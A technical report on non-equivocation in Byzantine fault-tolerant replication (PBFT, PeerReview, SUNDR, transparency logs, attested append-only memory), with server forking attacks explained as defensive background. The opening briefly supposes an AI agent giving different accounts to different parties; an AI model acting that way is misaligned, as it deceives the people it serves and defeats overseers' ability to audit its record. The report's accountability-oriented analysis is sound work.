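# Non-equivocation primitives in Byzantine fault-tolerant systems, and what they imply for AI agents

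## What is equivocation, and why is it costly to tolerate?

In distributed computing, equivocation means making conflicting statements to different parties about a matter on which the rules allow only one statement. A storage server equivocates if it shows one client a log of five operations and shows another client the same log with the last operation missing. Each log is coherent on its own, so the clients discover the conflict only if they compare them. A non-equivocation primitive is a device or data structure that prevents this by ensuring that a sender can get at most one message accepted as valid for any given question. Engineers developed such primitives for groups of computers that must agree even when some of them are broken or under an attacker's control. An AI agent that deals with many people and programs at once could likewise give each a different account, so some of the results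 may also apply to AI agents.

Three processors are enough to tolerate one faulty processor if it merely stops, but not if it sends inconsistent information to the other two. Until Pease, Shostak and Lamport published *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* in 1980, engineers generally assumed that three were enough for any single fault.

### Machines, faults and proofs of authorship

A service that has to survive failures usually runs on several machines, called replicas. Each replica holds a copy of the service's state and applies the same requests in the same order. If the program is deterministic and every replica starts from the same state, the replicas stay identical as long as they agree on the order of requests. In this report, n is the number of replicas and f is the largest number that may be faulty.

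A machine with a crash fault stops permanently, while one with a Byzantine fault can do anything, including sending false data, staying silent towards some peers, or working with other faulty machines. Faults can threaten two guarantees, safety and liveness. Safety means that the system never accepts anything wrong. For a replicated service, this usually means that all completed requests appear to have run one at a time in a single order. Liveness means that the system keeps making progress, so that a correct client eventually gets an answer. It is easy to guarantee either one alone, since a service that never answers is safe, but hard to guarantee both.

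The protocols also need a few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns data of any length into a short digest, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag computed with a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The receiver learns who sent the message but cannot prove it to anyone else, because the receiver could have made the tag with the same key.

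*On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) captures this difference by defining transferable authentication. Authentication is transferable if, whenever one correct process forwards a message and its token to another, both get the same result when they check the token. Signatures have this property, but MACs don't, even when the sender attaches an array of them, one for each recipient.

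Transferable evidence, such as a signature, has always been slow to produce or large to send. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) reported that a 200 MHz Pentium Pro took 43 milliseconds to generate an RSA signature and 10.3 microseconds to compute the MAC of a 64-byte message. Its protocol used MACs for nearly everything and kept signatures for the rare messages that replace a failed leader. That hardware is obsolete, but signatures designed to resist quantum computers have reopened the gap, this time in size. *Vantage* (Polyanskii, 2026) gives 2,420 bytes for one such signature, about 38 times the size of a common older kind, and 16 bytes for a MAC. In a group of 100 replicas, of which 33 may be faulty, a bundle of 67 votes signed this way takes up about 162 kilobytes.

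### Three machines and one faulty leader

*Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives about the smallest possible example. Replica A is the leader and is faulty; B and C are correct. Since one of the three may be down, each replica acts once it has two votes out of three. A sends B a proposal and a vote for it, then sends C a different proposal and a vote for that one. B counts its own vote and A's, which makes a majority, and executes the request. C does the same with the other request. B and C both followed the rules, but their copies of the service now differ.

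*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows that B and C cannot solve this by checking with each other if messages carry no signatures. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, then hears from Lieutenant 2 that the commander said "retreat". Either the commander sent both orders, or the commander sent "attack" to both lieutenants and Lieutenant 2 is lying. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases. A loyal lieutenant has to obey a loyal commander, so Lieutenant 1 must attack if Lieutenant 2 is the liar, and therefore must attack in the other case too. By the same argument, Lieutenant 2 must retreat on receiving "retreat". A treacherous commander can thus make two loyal lieutenants act differently.

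The result extends to larger groups by simulation. Suppose some algorithm let 3m generals cope with m traitors. Three generals could then run it, each simulating m of the 3m, and solve the three-general problem, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues warned that they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and knew of no area of computer science or mathematics where informal reasoning was more likely to go wrong.

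Signed orders solve the lieutenants' problem. Lieutenant 2 can forward the commander's signed "retreat" but cannot forge one, and Lamport and colleagues proved that signatures make the problem solvable for any number of traitors. However, their proof assumes that a general can detect the absence of a message. That assumption fails on the internet, where a machine that has received nothing from a peer cannot tell whether the peer has failed or the network is slow.

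Theorists model this as partial synchrony, in which messages may take arbitrarily long until some unknown moment, after which they arrive within a fixed time. A short proof on Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, shows the effect of these delays by dividing the machines into groups A, B and C, each with at most f members, and comparing three situations.

- C has crashed, and A and B start with the value 1. They cannot wait for C for ever, so they must settle on 1.
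- A has crashed, and B and C start with the value 0. They must settle on 0.
- Nobody has crashed. A starts with 1 and C starts with 0, but messages between A and C are slow, and B is faulty. B behaves towards A as though its starting value were 1, and towards C as though it were 0.

In the last situation, A receives exactly what it would have received if C had crashed, so it settles on 1. Likewise, C receives what it would have received if A had crashed, so it settles on 0. Signatures do not help here, because B's members can sign both sets of messages with their own keys, and A and C cannot exchange them in time. The argument depends on both B's double behaviour and the slow link. If faults are only crashes, or if messages always arrive within a known time, a group can tolerate a third or more of its members being faulty, as long as they are a minority. Nobody can guarantee how quickly the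 internet will deliver messages, which is a good reason to try to prevent B's double behaviour.

### The quorum arithmetic

The standard argument for how many replicas a group needs is based on quorums. A quorum is the number of matching votes a protocol requires before it acts.

A replica can wait for at most n − f votes, because f machines may never respond. Any two quorums of that size have 2(n − f) members in total, counting shared machines twice. There are only n machines, so at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f of them must belong to both quorums.

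If faulty machines can equivocate and the overlap between two quorums consists entirely of them, they can vote for one request in the first quorum and another in the second, and both requests go through. The overlap must therefore contain at least f + 1 machines, so that at least one is correct and votes for only one request. Since the overlap can be as small as n − 2f, this requires n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1.

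If faulty machines cannot equivocate, the overlap needs to contain only one machine. That machine can be faulty, since it still cannot get two different votes accepted. The requirement is therefore n − 2f ≥ 1, or n ≥ 2f + 1.

Tolerating one Byzantine fault takes four machines if equivocation is possible and three if it is prevented. For ten faults, the numbers are 31 and 21. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary crash-tolerant replication also needs the lower number. Non-equivocation primitives are attractive because they protect against arbitrary misbehaviour with the same number of machines that operators already pay for to survive crashes.

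The argument so far is intuitive, and only part of it translates directly into a theorem. In *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters*, Gunn, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that when messages can be delayed, any two quorums must share at least one machine that cannot fail in a fully Byzantine way. Their proof follows the same three situations described above, with the shared machines in the role of B. They describe this condition as necessary but not sufficient. Preventing equivocation is also not enough by itself to make 2f + 1 machines sufficient, because Clement and colleagues proved that the group also needs transferable authentication. In practice, Zhang and colleagues observe that with 2f + 1 replicas and quorums of f + 1, two quorums may have only a faulty replica in common. That replica cannot contradict itself, but it can withhold information, so protocols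 need extra mechanisms to handle this.

### What PBFT spends on the problem

PBFT, which Castro and Liskov introduced in 1999, is the best-known protocol that tolerates equivocation. It uses n = 3f + 1 replicas and quorums of 2f + 1. It divides time into numbered views, and in each view one replica, the primary (or leader), proposes the order of requests. Each request passes through three phases.

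1. Pre-prepare. The primary gives the request a sequence number and sends the number and the request's digest to the other replicas, the backups. A backup accepts only if it has not already accepted a different digest for the same view and sequence number.
2. Prepare. Each backup that accepted the proposal announces this to all the others. A replica counts the request as prepared once it holds the proposal and 2f matching announcements from different backups.
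3. Commit. Each prepared replica announces that it is prepared. A replica that has collected 2f + 1 matching commit messages executes the request as soon as it has executed everything with a lower number.

The replicas then reply directly to the client, which accepts a result once f + 1 replicas have sent it, because at least one of them must be correct.

The prepare phase handles a primary that sends conflicting requests to different replicas. If two correct replicas had prepared different requests for the same position in the same view, then two groups of 2f + 1 replicas would have backed different digests. Those groups share at least f + 1 replicas, so at least one correct replica would have backed both digests, which a correct replica never does. The commit phase ensures that a decision survives when a new primary takes over.

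*Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) describes the extra round as the traditional way to cope with equivocation. A faulty leader can still send conflicting proposals, but its followers exchange messages so that at most one proposal can take effect. *DuoBFT* (2020) compares PBFT with MinBFT, which uses a trusted counter to number messages. To tolerate one fault, PBFT needs one more replica and one more communication phase than MinBFT. According to *Vivisecting the Dissection*, a PBFT leader handles roughly 6f messages per decision, while a MinBFT leader handles roughly 2f.

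Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this matters in practice. Giantsidi and colleagues write that operators rarely adopt Byzantine-tolerant protocols, and blame both complexity and limited performance. The performance objection looks weaker than it once did. Castro and Liskov's replicated file system was only 3% slower than the standard unreplicated one on their benchmark, and Bessani and colleagues consider high throughput mostly solved, with several systems reaching a million or more operations per second in a small group.

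The cost of additional replicas is harder to dismiss. The replica count is sufficient only if machines fail independently, and identical machines don't fail independently under attack, because one exploit works on all of them. Castro and Liskov therefore recommended that each replica run a different implementation of the service and a different operating system, with its own root password and its own administrator. Few truly different operating systems and implementations exist, and they are expensive to maintain, so adding a fourth replica costs much more than duplicating the third.

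### Four replicas, two of them faulty

What happens when the faulty machines outnumber the limit? Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007), in *Attested Append-Only Memory*, work through a case with four PBFT replicas, r0 to r3. The group is built to survive one fault, so its quorum is three. Here r1 and r2 are both faulty, and the two correct replicas, r0 and r3, temporarily cannot reach each other. (The attack is easiest to follow if r1 is also the primary.)

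Client a sends a request. The faulty pair runs the protocol with r0 and leaves r3 out. Three replicas back the request, which is a quorum, and r0 commits it at position 1. Later, client b sends a different request. The faulty pair now runs the protocol with r3, which never saw the first request, as though position 1 were still free. Again three replicas back the request, and r3 commits it at position 1. The two quorums, {r0, r1, r2} and {r1, r2, r3}, overlap only in the faulty replicas, r1 and r2.

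The clients are also misled. Each needs two matching replies. Honest replica r0 supplies one of client a's, and honest replica r3 supplies one of client b's, so both clients have what the protocol counts as proof that their own request came first.

The outcome changes if r1 and r2 cannot get two different statements accepted for position 1 of the same view. Once they have backed client a's request to r0, they cannot show r3 valid support for client b's. r3 then has only its own vote, not the three it needs, and commits nothing. The service may still stall, because r1 and r2 can fall silent and two correct replicas do not make a quorum, but r0 and r3 will not commit different requests for that position. For a bank that processes large payments, as Chun and colleagues suggest, a stalled ledger is much better than an inconsistent one.

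### A formal definition

"Unable to get two different statements accepted" needs a precise form, and Clement and colleagues supplied one. A process p attaches to each message m a key k, which is a natural number. Write valid_p(k, m) for the claim that k validates m and that p generated the pair. Non-equivocation is then the guarantee that

valid_p(k, m) and valid_p(k, m′) together imply m = m′.

The key k is the context identifier, a label to which p may bind only one statement. In a replication protocol it would stand for something like "my commit message for position 1 in view 3". Bessani and colleagues list its usual components as the sender's identity, the view, the sequence number and the protocol phase. Together these identify an occasion that calls for one statement and never recurs.

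Signatures alone do not stop a sender from equivocating. With unforgeable signatures, one signature cannot fit two messages, but a faulty machine can sign each message separately, and both signatures will verify. The two signatures are evidence of equivocation if the recipients later compare them.

A sender that chooses its own key k can assign "pay Alice" to key 17 and "pay Bob" to key 18 and still satisfy the formula. Recipients must therefore either know in advance which key belongs to which decision, or insist on seeing every numbered message in order, without gaps, so that the sender cannot hide the conflicting one.

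The formula also doesn't require m to be true. A machine complies if it sends the same falsehood to everybody or sends nothing at all. Chun and colleagues say explicitly that the single answer a host can give may still be wrong in a way nobody can detect.

### Whose machine is it?

Ordinary software on the faulty machine cannot enforce this guarantee, because whoever controls the machine controls the software. Enforcement requires a trusted component, a small part assumed to follow its specification even when the rest fails. Whether that assumption is believable depends on who might attack the component, and Chun and colleagues distinguish two cases.

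In the faulty application model, the owner means well, but an outsider has compromised the software with, say, a worm. One example is a bank that owns all its replicas and guards them physically. The bank can set up the trusted component itself, and a software barrier may be enough to protect it. The component could run as an isolated process, in a separate virtual machine, or inside the hypervisor, the layer of software that keeps virtual machines apart.

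In the faulty operator model, the owner is the adversary, for example a storage company that wants to show different customers different histories. Such an owner can replace the hypervisor, edit the disk and reboot at will, so none of those barriers stops it. Chun and colleagues consider five ways to build a trusted component. All five withstand compromised software, but only two withstand a malicious owner: a separate service run by a trusted outside provider, and tamper-resistant hardware. Both require customers to trust a third party instead of the owner.

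The protocols treat a Byzantine fault the same way whoever caused it. The cause matters when someone has to justify the claim that no more than f machines will fail, or that a trusted component will stay trustworthy. For example, Giantsidi and colleagues recently built a network card that is meant to work even if an attacker controls the host's operating system and tries to reprogram the card, but they trust the card's manufacturer, supply chain and physical package.

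## What can signed hash chains do without trusted hardware?

Ordinary cryptography cannot stop a machine from equivocating, but it can make the machine leave proof that it did. Usually, each machine keeps a signed log in the form of a hash chain, and other machines compare what they have received from that machine.

### Building a chain and forking it

Suppose a server has ten units of storage to lend and records every event in a log. Write H for the hash function, ‖ for joining pieces of data end to end, and h₀ for a fixed starting value that everyone knows. The server computes one digest per entry, and each digest takes in the one before it:

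- h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ 1 ‖ "open with 10 units")
- h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ 2 ‖ "lend 2 units to Dana")
- h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ 3 ‖ "Dana returns 2 units")
- h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ 4 ‖ "lend 8 units to Alice")

The latest digest, h₄, is the head of the chain. The server signs the pair (4, h₄) and sends it to Alice, which commits the server to all four entries in that order. If it later changes entry 2 to "lend 3 units to Dana", h₂ changes, so h₃ and h₄ change too, and the log no longer matches the head that Alice holds. To avoid this, the server would have to find two inputs with the same digest, which is infeasible. Alice therefore needs to store only one short signed value. She can ask for the log at any time, recompute the digests and compare the last one with h₄. To check only entries 3 and 4, she needs just those two entries and h₂.

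Now the server forks its log. It goes back to h₃, computes a different fourth digest, h₄′ = H(h₃ ‖ 4 ‖ "lend 5 units to Carol"), then signs (4, h₄′) and sends that to Carol. When Alice and Carol ask for the log, each gets four entries that match the head she received. Neither log shows the server lending more than it had, although it has promised 13 units out of ten. Alice cannot discover this alone, because an honest server that had never dealt with Carol would have sent her the same data.

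If Alice and Carol compare heads, they will see that the server signed two different digests for position 4. An honest server signs only one digest per position, so the two signed statements prove that the server is faulty. Anyone with the server's public key can check this proof without seeing the log or trusting Alice or Carol, since neither could have forged the signatures. MACs would not give them such a proof because they are not transferable.

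The proof is less direct if the heads have different positions. Suppose the server adds two more entries to Carol's branch and gives her only the head at position 6. Alice's head at position 4 doesn't directly contradict it, so somebody has to ask the server for the entries in between. A server with a single log can always produce entries that lead from h₄ to h₆. A server that has forked its log can't, but it can refuse to answer, and on a slow network a refusal looks the same as a delay.

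A signed chain therefore does not meet the definition of non-equivocation, because both fourth entries pass as valid for the same context identifier. It guarantees only that anyone who has both heads can prove the contradiction.

### PeerReview: witnesses and replay

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) presents a general system for bringing the chain heads together. (The storage server above is a variant of the paper's example.) The system assigns each machine, or node, a set of witnesses, which are other nodes that check its log.

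1. Commitment. Before node i sends a message to node j, i logs the message and attaches its signed log position. Node j recomputes the digest from the message itself, so i cannot send one thing and log another. Then j logs the receipt and returns an acknowledgement with its own signed position. Each node now holds a signed head from the other. A receipt entry must include the sender's signature, so a node cannot invent messages that it never received.
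2. Forwarding. Node j passes i's signed heads on to i's witnesses. From time to time, each witness takes the heads with the lowest and highest positions, asks i for every entry between them, and checks that all the other heads it holds lie on that one chain. Alice and Carol would not need to meet, because both would forward their heads to the same witnesses.
3. Tracing accomplices. The witnesses also extract from i's log the signed heads that i received from other nodes, and send them to those nodes' witnesses. Otherwise i could protect a faulty partner by keeping its signed heads to itself.
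4. Replay. Each witness runs a reference copy of i's program from a recent snapshot, feeds it the logged inputs, and compares its outputs with the logged ones. Any difference proves that i departed from the program.
5. Challenges. If i does not acknowledge a message or hand over log entries, another node can send a challenge through i's witnesses. They mark i as suspected until it answers.
6. Sharing evidence. Every node regularly fetches the evidence that other nodes' witnesses have collected, so all correct nodes eventually reach the same verdict.

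PeerReview distinguishes suspicion from exposure because a node's failure to answer doesn't prove that it is faulty. It exposes a node only when there is proof against it, and that verdict is permanent. A suspected node can clear itself by answering. Until then, correct nodes can refuse to deal with it, which discourages silence. Haeberlen and colleagues proved that a correct node is never exposed and never stays suspected forever. They also proved that any fault that affects a correct node eventually leads to the exposure or lasting suspicion of a faulty node involved in it.

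The PeerReview paper tested this on ePOST, an email service in which users' computers store everyone's mail. Three faulty nodes held the three main copies of an object and replied that it did not exist. The node that had stored the object went offline before the node that wanted it arrived, so the two could never have compared records. PeerReview exposed the faulty nodes after their first false reply.

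Detecting faults requires much weaker assumptions than tolerating them. PBFT needs more than two-thirds of its replicas to be correct, while PeerReview only needs each node or at least one of its witnesses to be correct. If a node and all its witnesses are faulty, PeerReview may miss faults, but it still won't expose a correct node.

The drawback is that detection comes only after a fault has affected a correct node. In the earlier attack on four PBFT replicas, signed logs would let the two correct replicas prove afterwards who was responsible, but both conflicting requests would already have gone through. Haeberlen and colleagues accept that accountability alone is not enough when the damage cannot be undone, such as when a cash machine dispenses money.

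PeerReview also cannot detect some misconduct. A faulty weather station can log a light breeze as a gale, and replay will not reveal this because the false reading is an input. If one faulty node sends an incriminating message to another faulty node, which does not report it and otherwise behaves correctly, no correct node sees the evidence. PeerReview cannot flag behaviour that its reference program allows, such as contributing no space to a shared storage system that sets no minimum.

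### What PeerReview costs

As the system grows, tracing accomplices becomes the most resource-intensive step. If every node has ψ witnesses, each witness of one node has to send signed heads to every witness of another, so this traffic grows with ψ². Storage and processing grow only in proportion to ψ.

Haeberlen and colleagues replayed one day of real ePOST traffic from 25 users. With five witnesses per node, average traffic rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second per node. They estimated that a home connection of the time, with 512 kilobits per second of upload capacity, could support 13 witnesses. If up to 10% of the nodes may be faulty, catching every fault with certainty requires each node to have as many witnesses as there could be faulty nodes, which is a tenth of the system. A limit of 13 witnesses per node therefore limits the system to about 130 nodes.

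Accepting a small chance of missing a fault greatly reduces the number of witnesses each node needs. If a tenth of the nodes are faulty and witnesses are chosen at random, the chance that all ψ witnesses of a given node are faulty is about 0.1^ψ, or one in ten billion with ten witnesses. In a system of 10,000 nodes, the chance that any node has an entirely faulty witness set is then about one in a million. Certainty would take 1,000 witnesses per node. Haeberlen and colleagues combined smaller witness sets with forwarding only a random sample of the signed heads. They accepted a further one-in-a-million chance of missing any given fault, and calculated that ePOST could then grow beyond 10,000 nodes. Other researchers later rebuilt PeerReview around a trusted counter, which makes much of the forwarding unnecessary.

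Replay takes processing time as well. In a test with four file servers and two witnesses per server, throughput fell to about a third because each server had to repeat the work of two others as well as its own. Servers with uneven workloads could delay audits until a quiet period and recover most of the lost throughput, but detection would be slower. Signing and checking messages added about 1.5 milliseconds per request on 2007 hardware, which is noticeable on a local network but not across the internet.

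Replay also requires the program to be deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always give the same outputs. Many programs aren't deterministic at first, but engineers can usually fix them, though a language model is harder to replay. If a program uses pseudo-random numbers, the snapshot can include the seed. If it reads the clock, the log can include the time of each event. Haeberlen and colleagues had to write a 467-line patch for the Linux kernel, partly because its file system chose disk blocks at random.

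Only the replay step depends on determinism. The signed log and the search for forks work for any program. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that some applications could keep the log and replace replay with another kind of check, such as a court inspecting the record of an electronic election. Being able to use the log without replay is useful for AI agents, and some recent protocols use hash chains for them.

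Witnesses can also see whatever they replay, so Haeberlen and colleagues advise keeping cryptographic keys and private text out of the part of the program that witnesses check. In ePOST, witnesses checked only the layer that stores and routes encrypted objects, so the mail stayed confidential.

### Forking a shared file server

In PeerReview, the node under suspicion signs its own log. Shared storage is different because many users write to the same files and the server decides which changes each user sees. *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2004) describes a file system designed for this situation, with open-source software in mind. At the time, one hosting site held the code of more than 20,000 packages, and in 2003 an intruder gained full control of the main code server of Debian, a widely used version of Linux.

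SUNDR's users sign their changes with keys the server doesn't have, so a malicious server can hide a change but cannot invent one. Li and colleagues explain this attack with a deliberately inefficient version of the system. The server stores a list of every read and write, and each user's signature covers the new operation and the entire history before it. For each operation, a client downloads the history, checks the signatures and confirms that its own last operation is there, then adds the new operation and signs the result.

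Suppose Alice changes a file and Bob then reads it. In a forking attack, the server sends Bob the history without Alice's change. Every signature in that history is valid and it includes Bob's previous operation, so his client adds "Bob reads the file" and signs. There are now two signed histories, one ending with Alice's change and the other with Bob's read, and neither is an earlier version of the other.

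To avoid detection, the server must now hide all of Alice's later operations from Bob, and all of Bob's from Alice. If it shows Bob a later operation by Alice, his client will notice that the history she signed does not include his read. Alice's client will similarly notice a missing operation if the server shows her anything new from Bob. Mazières and Shasha (2002), in *Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage*, called this property fork consistency. If the server delays one user from seeing even a single change by another, the two will never see each other's changes again. Users can easily overlook one missing change, but they will probably notice if they stop seeing each other's work entirely.

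Equivalently, Li and colleagues say that if Alice's client accepts a change by Bob, then Alice and Bob had identical, correct views of the file system at least until Bob made that change.

The implemented version avoids sending whole histories. Each user signs a digest of the files they can write, together with a list of counters, one for each user. The client raises its own user's counter by one and copies the latest values it has seen for everyone else. One list is at or before another if none of its counters is higher than the matching counter in the other list. When the server is honest, all the signed lists form a single order.

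A fork breaks that order. Suppose the latest list is (Alice 2, Bob 1). Alice makes a change and signs (Alice 3, Bob 1). The server hides this change from Bob, who signs (Alice 2, Bob 2). Alice's counter is higher in her list and Bob's is higher in his, so neither list can come before the other, and any client that sees both can detect that the server has forked the file system. Li and colleagues found that the system performed comparably to NFS, the standard network file system, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

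Fork consistency is the strongest guarantee available without a trusted party online. If Alice makes a change and disconnects, and Bob connects later without knowing she was there, the server can discard her change and Bob cannot tell. Li and colleagues suggest adding a small trusted machine whose only job is to update one file every five seconds. After a fork, its updates can reach only one branch, so users on the other branch soon see them stop. Users who still see fresh updates know that any split between them is at most five seconds old.

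SUNDR also leaves its users to repair the damage after an attack. They may hold different versions of the same files and have to merge them, perhaps with the tools programmers already use to combine conflicting edits.

### Making sure the heads meet

Modern transparency logs, which publish records such as website certificates or users' encryption keys, face the same problem on a larger scale. Their operators and users have three main ways to make heads comparable. The first is gossip, in which clients pass on the heads they have received. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis of Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, found that sharing heads with an honest monitor lets the monitor detect equivocation but is not enough to hold an untrusted log accountable for false certificates. The second is co-signing, in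 which independent witnesses sign a head only if it extends the last one they saw from that log, and clients reject heads without enough witness signatures. The third is for the operator to publish each head on a bulletin board that everyone reads, such as a public blockchain, but this relies on the blockchain's participants to agree on one history. *Fortress* (2026) explores replacing both the bulletin board and separate gossip channels with users' existing social connections. The messaging service Signal introduced a form of co-signing in August 2026 to stop its server from giving different users different encryption keys for the same person. According to *How Trail of Bits helps verify the integrity of your Signal chats* (Hess, 2026), clients require recent signatures from three auditors, run by Signal, Cloudflare and the security firm Trail of Bits. A fully malicious server could keep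 up a split view for at most a week before clients began to show warnings.

The number of witness signatures that clients require matters because, as with quorums in replication, it determines whether any two groups of signers must overlap. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a directory of encryption keys whose clients require signatures from two of three witnesses. Any two pairs of witnesses share at least one member, so a fork requires a witness to sign both branches. One dishonest witness is enough if the operator shows a different branch to each of the two honest ones. Requiring three of ten is weaker still, because two groups of three need not overlap, so a fork could succeed even if every witness is honest. Valsorda's remedy is to give the log's monitors signatures from at least eight of the ten. Because eight and three add up to more than ten, at least one witness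 must have signed both what the monitors saw and what the client saw.

Co-signing comes closer to preventing equivocation than PeerReview or SUNDR, because a client can reject a head that lacks enough witness signatures before acting on it. The operator has to contact outside witnesses for every new head, which adds less than a second in Valsorda's system. That delay is small for a key directory but long for a replicated service that has to order thousands of requests per second.

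## How does attested append-only memory hold a node to one history?

Outside witnesses can stop a fork, but each check requires network communication. Chun and colleagues instead put the check inside the machine that might equivocate, using a small trusted component called attested append-only memory (A2M) that keeps logs for its host. The host can append entries and obtain signed statements about a log, but it cannot change existing entries. A2M reduces the required number of replicas to 2f + 1. According to Bessani and colleagues, an earlier trusted component called the TTCB had already done this, but the TTCB was itself a distributed system, whereas each A2M works alone inside one machine.

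### The interface

An A2M can hold several logs, each with a name q. The component numbers the entries upwards from 1 and stores a value x and a digest with each. If H is the position of the newest entry and h is a hash function, the digest is

d_H = h(H ‖ x ‖ d_(H−1)), with d₀ = 0.

This is an ordinary hash chain, except that the trusted component computes it instead of the host. To save memory, the component keeps only the latest part of each log, from a low position L up to H. It offers five operations.

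- append(q, x) puts x at the next free position and computes its digest. It fails if there is no room left.
- lookup(q, n, z) returns a signed statement, or attestation, about position n. The number z comes from whoever wants the answer.
- end(q, z) does the same for the newest entry.
- truncate(q, n) discards all entries below position n, which becomes the new L.
- advance(q, n, d, x) jumps forward to position n and puts x there. The host also supplies a digest d, which takes the place of d_(H−1) in the formula.

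A lookup can return four kinds of answer.

| Answer | When the component gives it | What else the attestation contains |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | Position n holds a value | The value and its digest |
| Unassigned | The log has not reached n | The current end, H |
| Skipped | An advance passed over n | The position the log jumped to |
| Forgotten | The host has truncated n | The lowest position still held, L |

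None of the five operations replaces a value. An unassigned position can become assigned or skipped, and later forgotten, but it can never return to an earlier state or take a second value, so the host cannot obtain attestations of two different values for the same position. This meets the definition of non-equivocation, with the log's name and the position together as the context identifier. Hosts normally append a message's hash rather than the message itself, so the component can use fixed-size slots.

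### What a verifier has to check

An attestation that position 4 holds a certain value never goes out of date, but an attestation about the end of a log can, because the log may grow. A server could save an end attestation from when its log had four entries and present it after the fifth arrived. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, with its question, and the component includes it in what it signs. Nobody could have guessed the number beforehand, so the component must have produced the attestation after the verifier asked. Freshness doesn't matter for an assigned entry, so Chun and colleagues' replicas use the entry's position as the nonce instead of a random number.

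A verifier also has to know which module and log to accept attestations from. A server with two A2M modules could put different values at position 5 in each, and both modules would be working correctly. It could do the same with two logs in one module. During setup, the server must therefore tell all possible verifiers its module's key and the name of the log it will use for each purpose. They then treat the key and the log name as part of the server's identity and reject attestations from any other module or log. A2M cannot protect this announcement. A server that names one log to Alice and another to Bob has equivocated before A2M is used, so the names have to reach everyone by some trustworthy route.

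The advance operation also allows two logs with different histories to produce the same digest. Suppose one host appends a, b and c, producing digests d₁, d₂ and d₃. A second host appends x at position 1, then calls advance to put c at position 3, supplying the d₂ it copied from the first host. Its component computes h(3 ‖ c ‖ d₂), which is d₃. Both components now attest to d₃ at position 3, although one log has a at position 1 and the other has x.

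If append were the only operation, equal digests would prove that two logs agree on everything up to that point. With advance also allowed, they prove only that both hosts have presented the same history, and either component may not have recorded every step. Chun and colleagues point this out in a footnote and say that a different interface could restore the stronger guarantee, but that their protocols don't need it. The protocols do need advance, because a replica that has missed part of the history has to resume from a checkpoint supplied by the others.

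### The server that hides recent entries

Without A2M, a storage server can show Alice five operations and Bob only the first four, because Bob can't tell where the log ends. With A2M, Bob sends the server a nonce and asks for an end attestation along with the history. The genuine attestation gives position 5 and the digest d₅, which Bob cannot reproduce from four entries. The server can't substitute an older end attestation for position 4, because it has the wrong nonce, or a fresh lookup of position 4, because it is labelled as a lookup and doesn't show that the log ends there. The server could also leave Alice's latest operation out of the log, but then it could not give her the attestation she needs before she treats the operation as complete. It can therefore hide the operation only by refusing to answer.

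Chun and colleagues developed this idea into A2M-Storage, a file server modelled on SUNDR. The server keeps one attested log of write requests and another of digests, each covering the whole file system after one write. To change a file, a client computes the resulting state and sends it to the server with the request, a nonce and the latest timestamp it knows. If another client has written since that timestamp, the server rejects the request and the client tries again from the newer state. Otherwise the server appends to both logs and returns an end attestation from each. A reader also gets both end attestations, and a proof that the latest digest covers the file's contents.

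A2M-Storage prevents forks, which SUNDR can only make permanent, so all completed operations fit into one order, a guarantee called linearizability. A2M-Storage clients are also simpler, since they store one timestamp instead of a counter for every user. An end attestation is fresh for each request, so it closes the five-second gap left by the trusted machine that SUNDR's designers suggested. The server can still stop serving, and a client can crowd out the others by writing constantly. The correctness argument for A2M-Storage is informal, and the paper's measurements cover only its replication protocols.

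### Protecting the replies to clients

Chun and colleagues built two versions of PBFT on A2M. The simpler one, A2M-PBFT-E (E for execution), leaves the messages between replicas unchanged and attests only replicas' replies to clients. After a replica commits the request for position n, it executes the request and appends the request's hash to its A2M log. It then looks up position n in the log, which produces an attestation, and sends this to the client with the result. The client waits for 2f + 1 matching replies out of 3f + 1 replicas, whereas PBFT would accept f + 1.

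With at most f faulty replicas, A2M-PBFT-E works like PBFT, since the attestations can only make clients stricter and the 2f + 1 correct replicas can always supply enough replies. When between f + 1 and 2f replicas are faulty, PBFT guarantees nothing, but A2M-PBFT-E remains safe. Any 2f + 1 replies include at least one from a correct replica, so the result is what the service should have produced from the attested history. Any two sets of 2f + 1 replies share at least one replica, which can attest to only one request at position n even if it is faulty, so two clients cannot accept different requests for that position. The same holds for all earlier positions, because matching digests commit the repliers to the same earlier requests.

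In the earlier attack on four replicas, the faulty r1 and r2 could still get r0 and r3 to commit different requests at position 1, because the votes between replicas carry no attestations. The last step is different, because each client now needs three matching replies and r1 and r2 can each put only one request at position 1. If both support client a, client b gets only one valid reply, from r3, and keeps waiting.

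No client has been misled, but r0 and r3 now hold incompatible logs, and one of them has in effect become faulty. The service may stop. Chun and colleagues expect an operator to take it offline, find where the histories diverged, repair the affected replicas, give them new log names and restart. A log's name is part of its replica's identity, so clients have to trust whoever announces the new names, which is a weakness if the operator is under suspicion.

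### Protecting the votes as well

The second version, A2M-PBFT-EA, also attests the messages by which replicas reach agreement (hence the final A). Each replica keeps its log of committed requests and adds five message logs: one for proposals and prepare votes, one for commit votes, one for checkpoints, and two for the messages that replace a leader. A replica must place a message in the right log before sending it.

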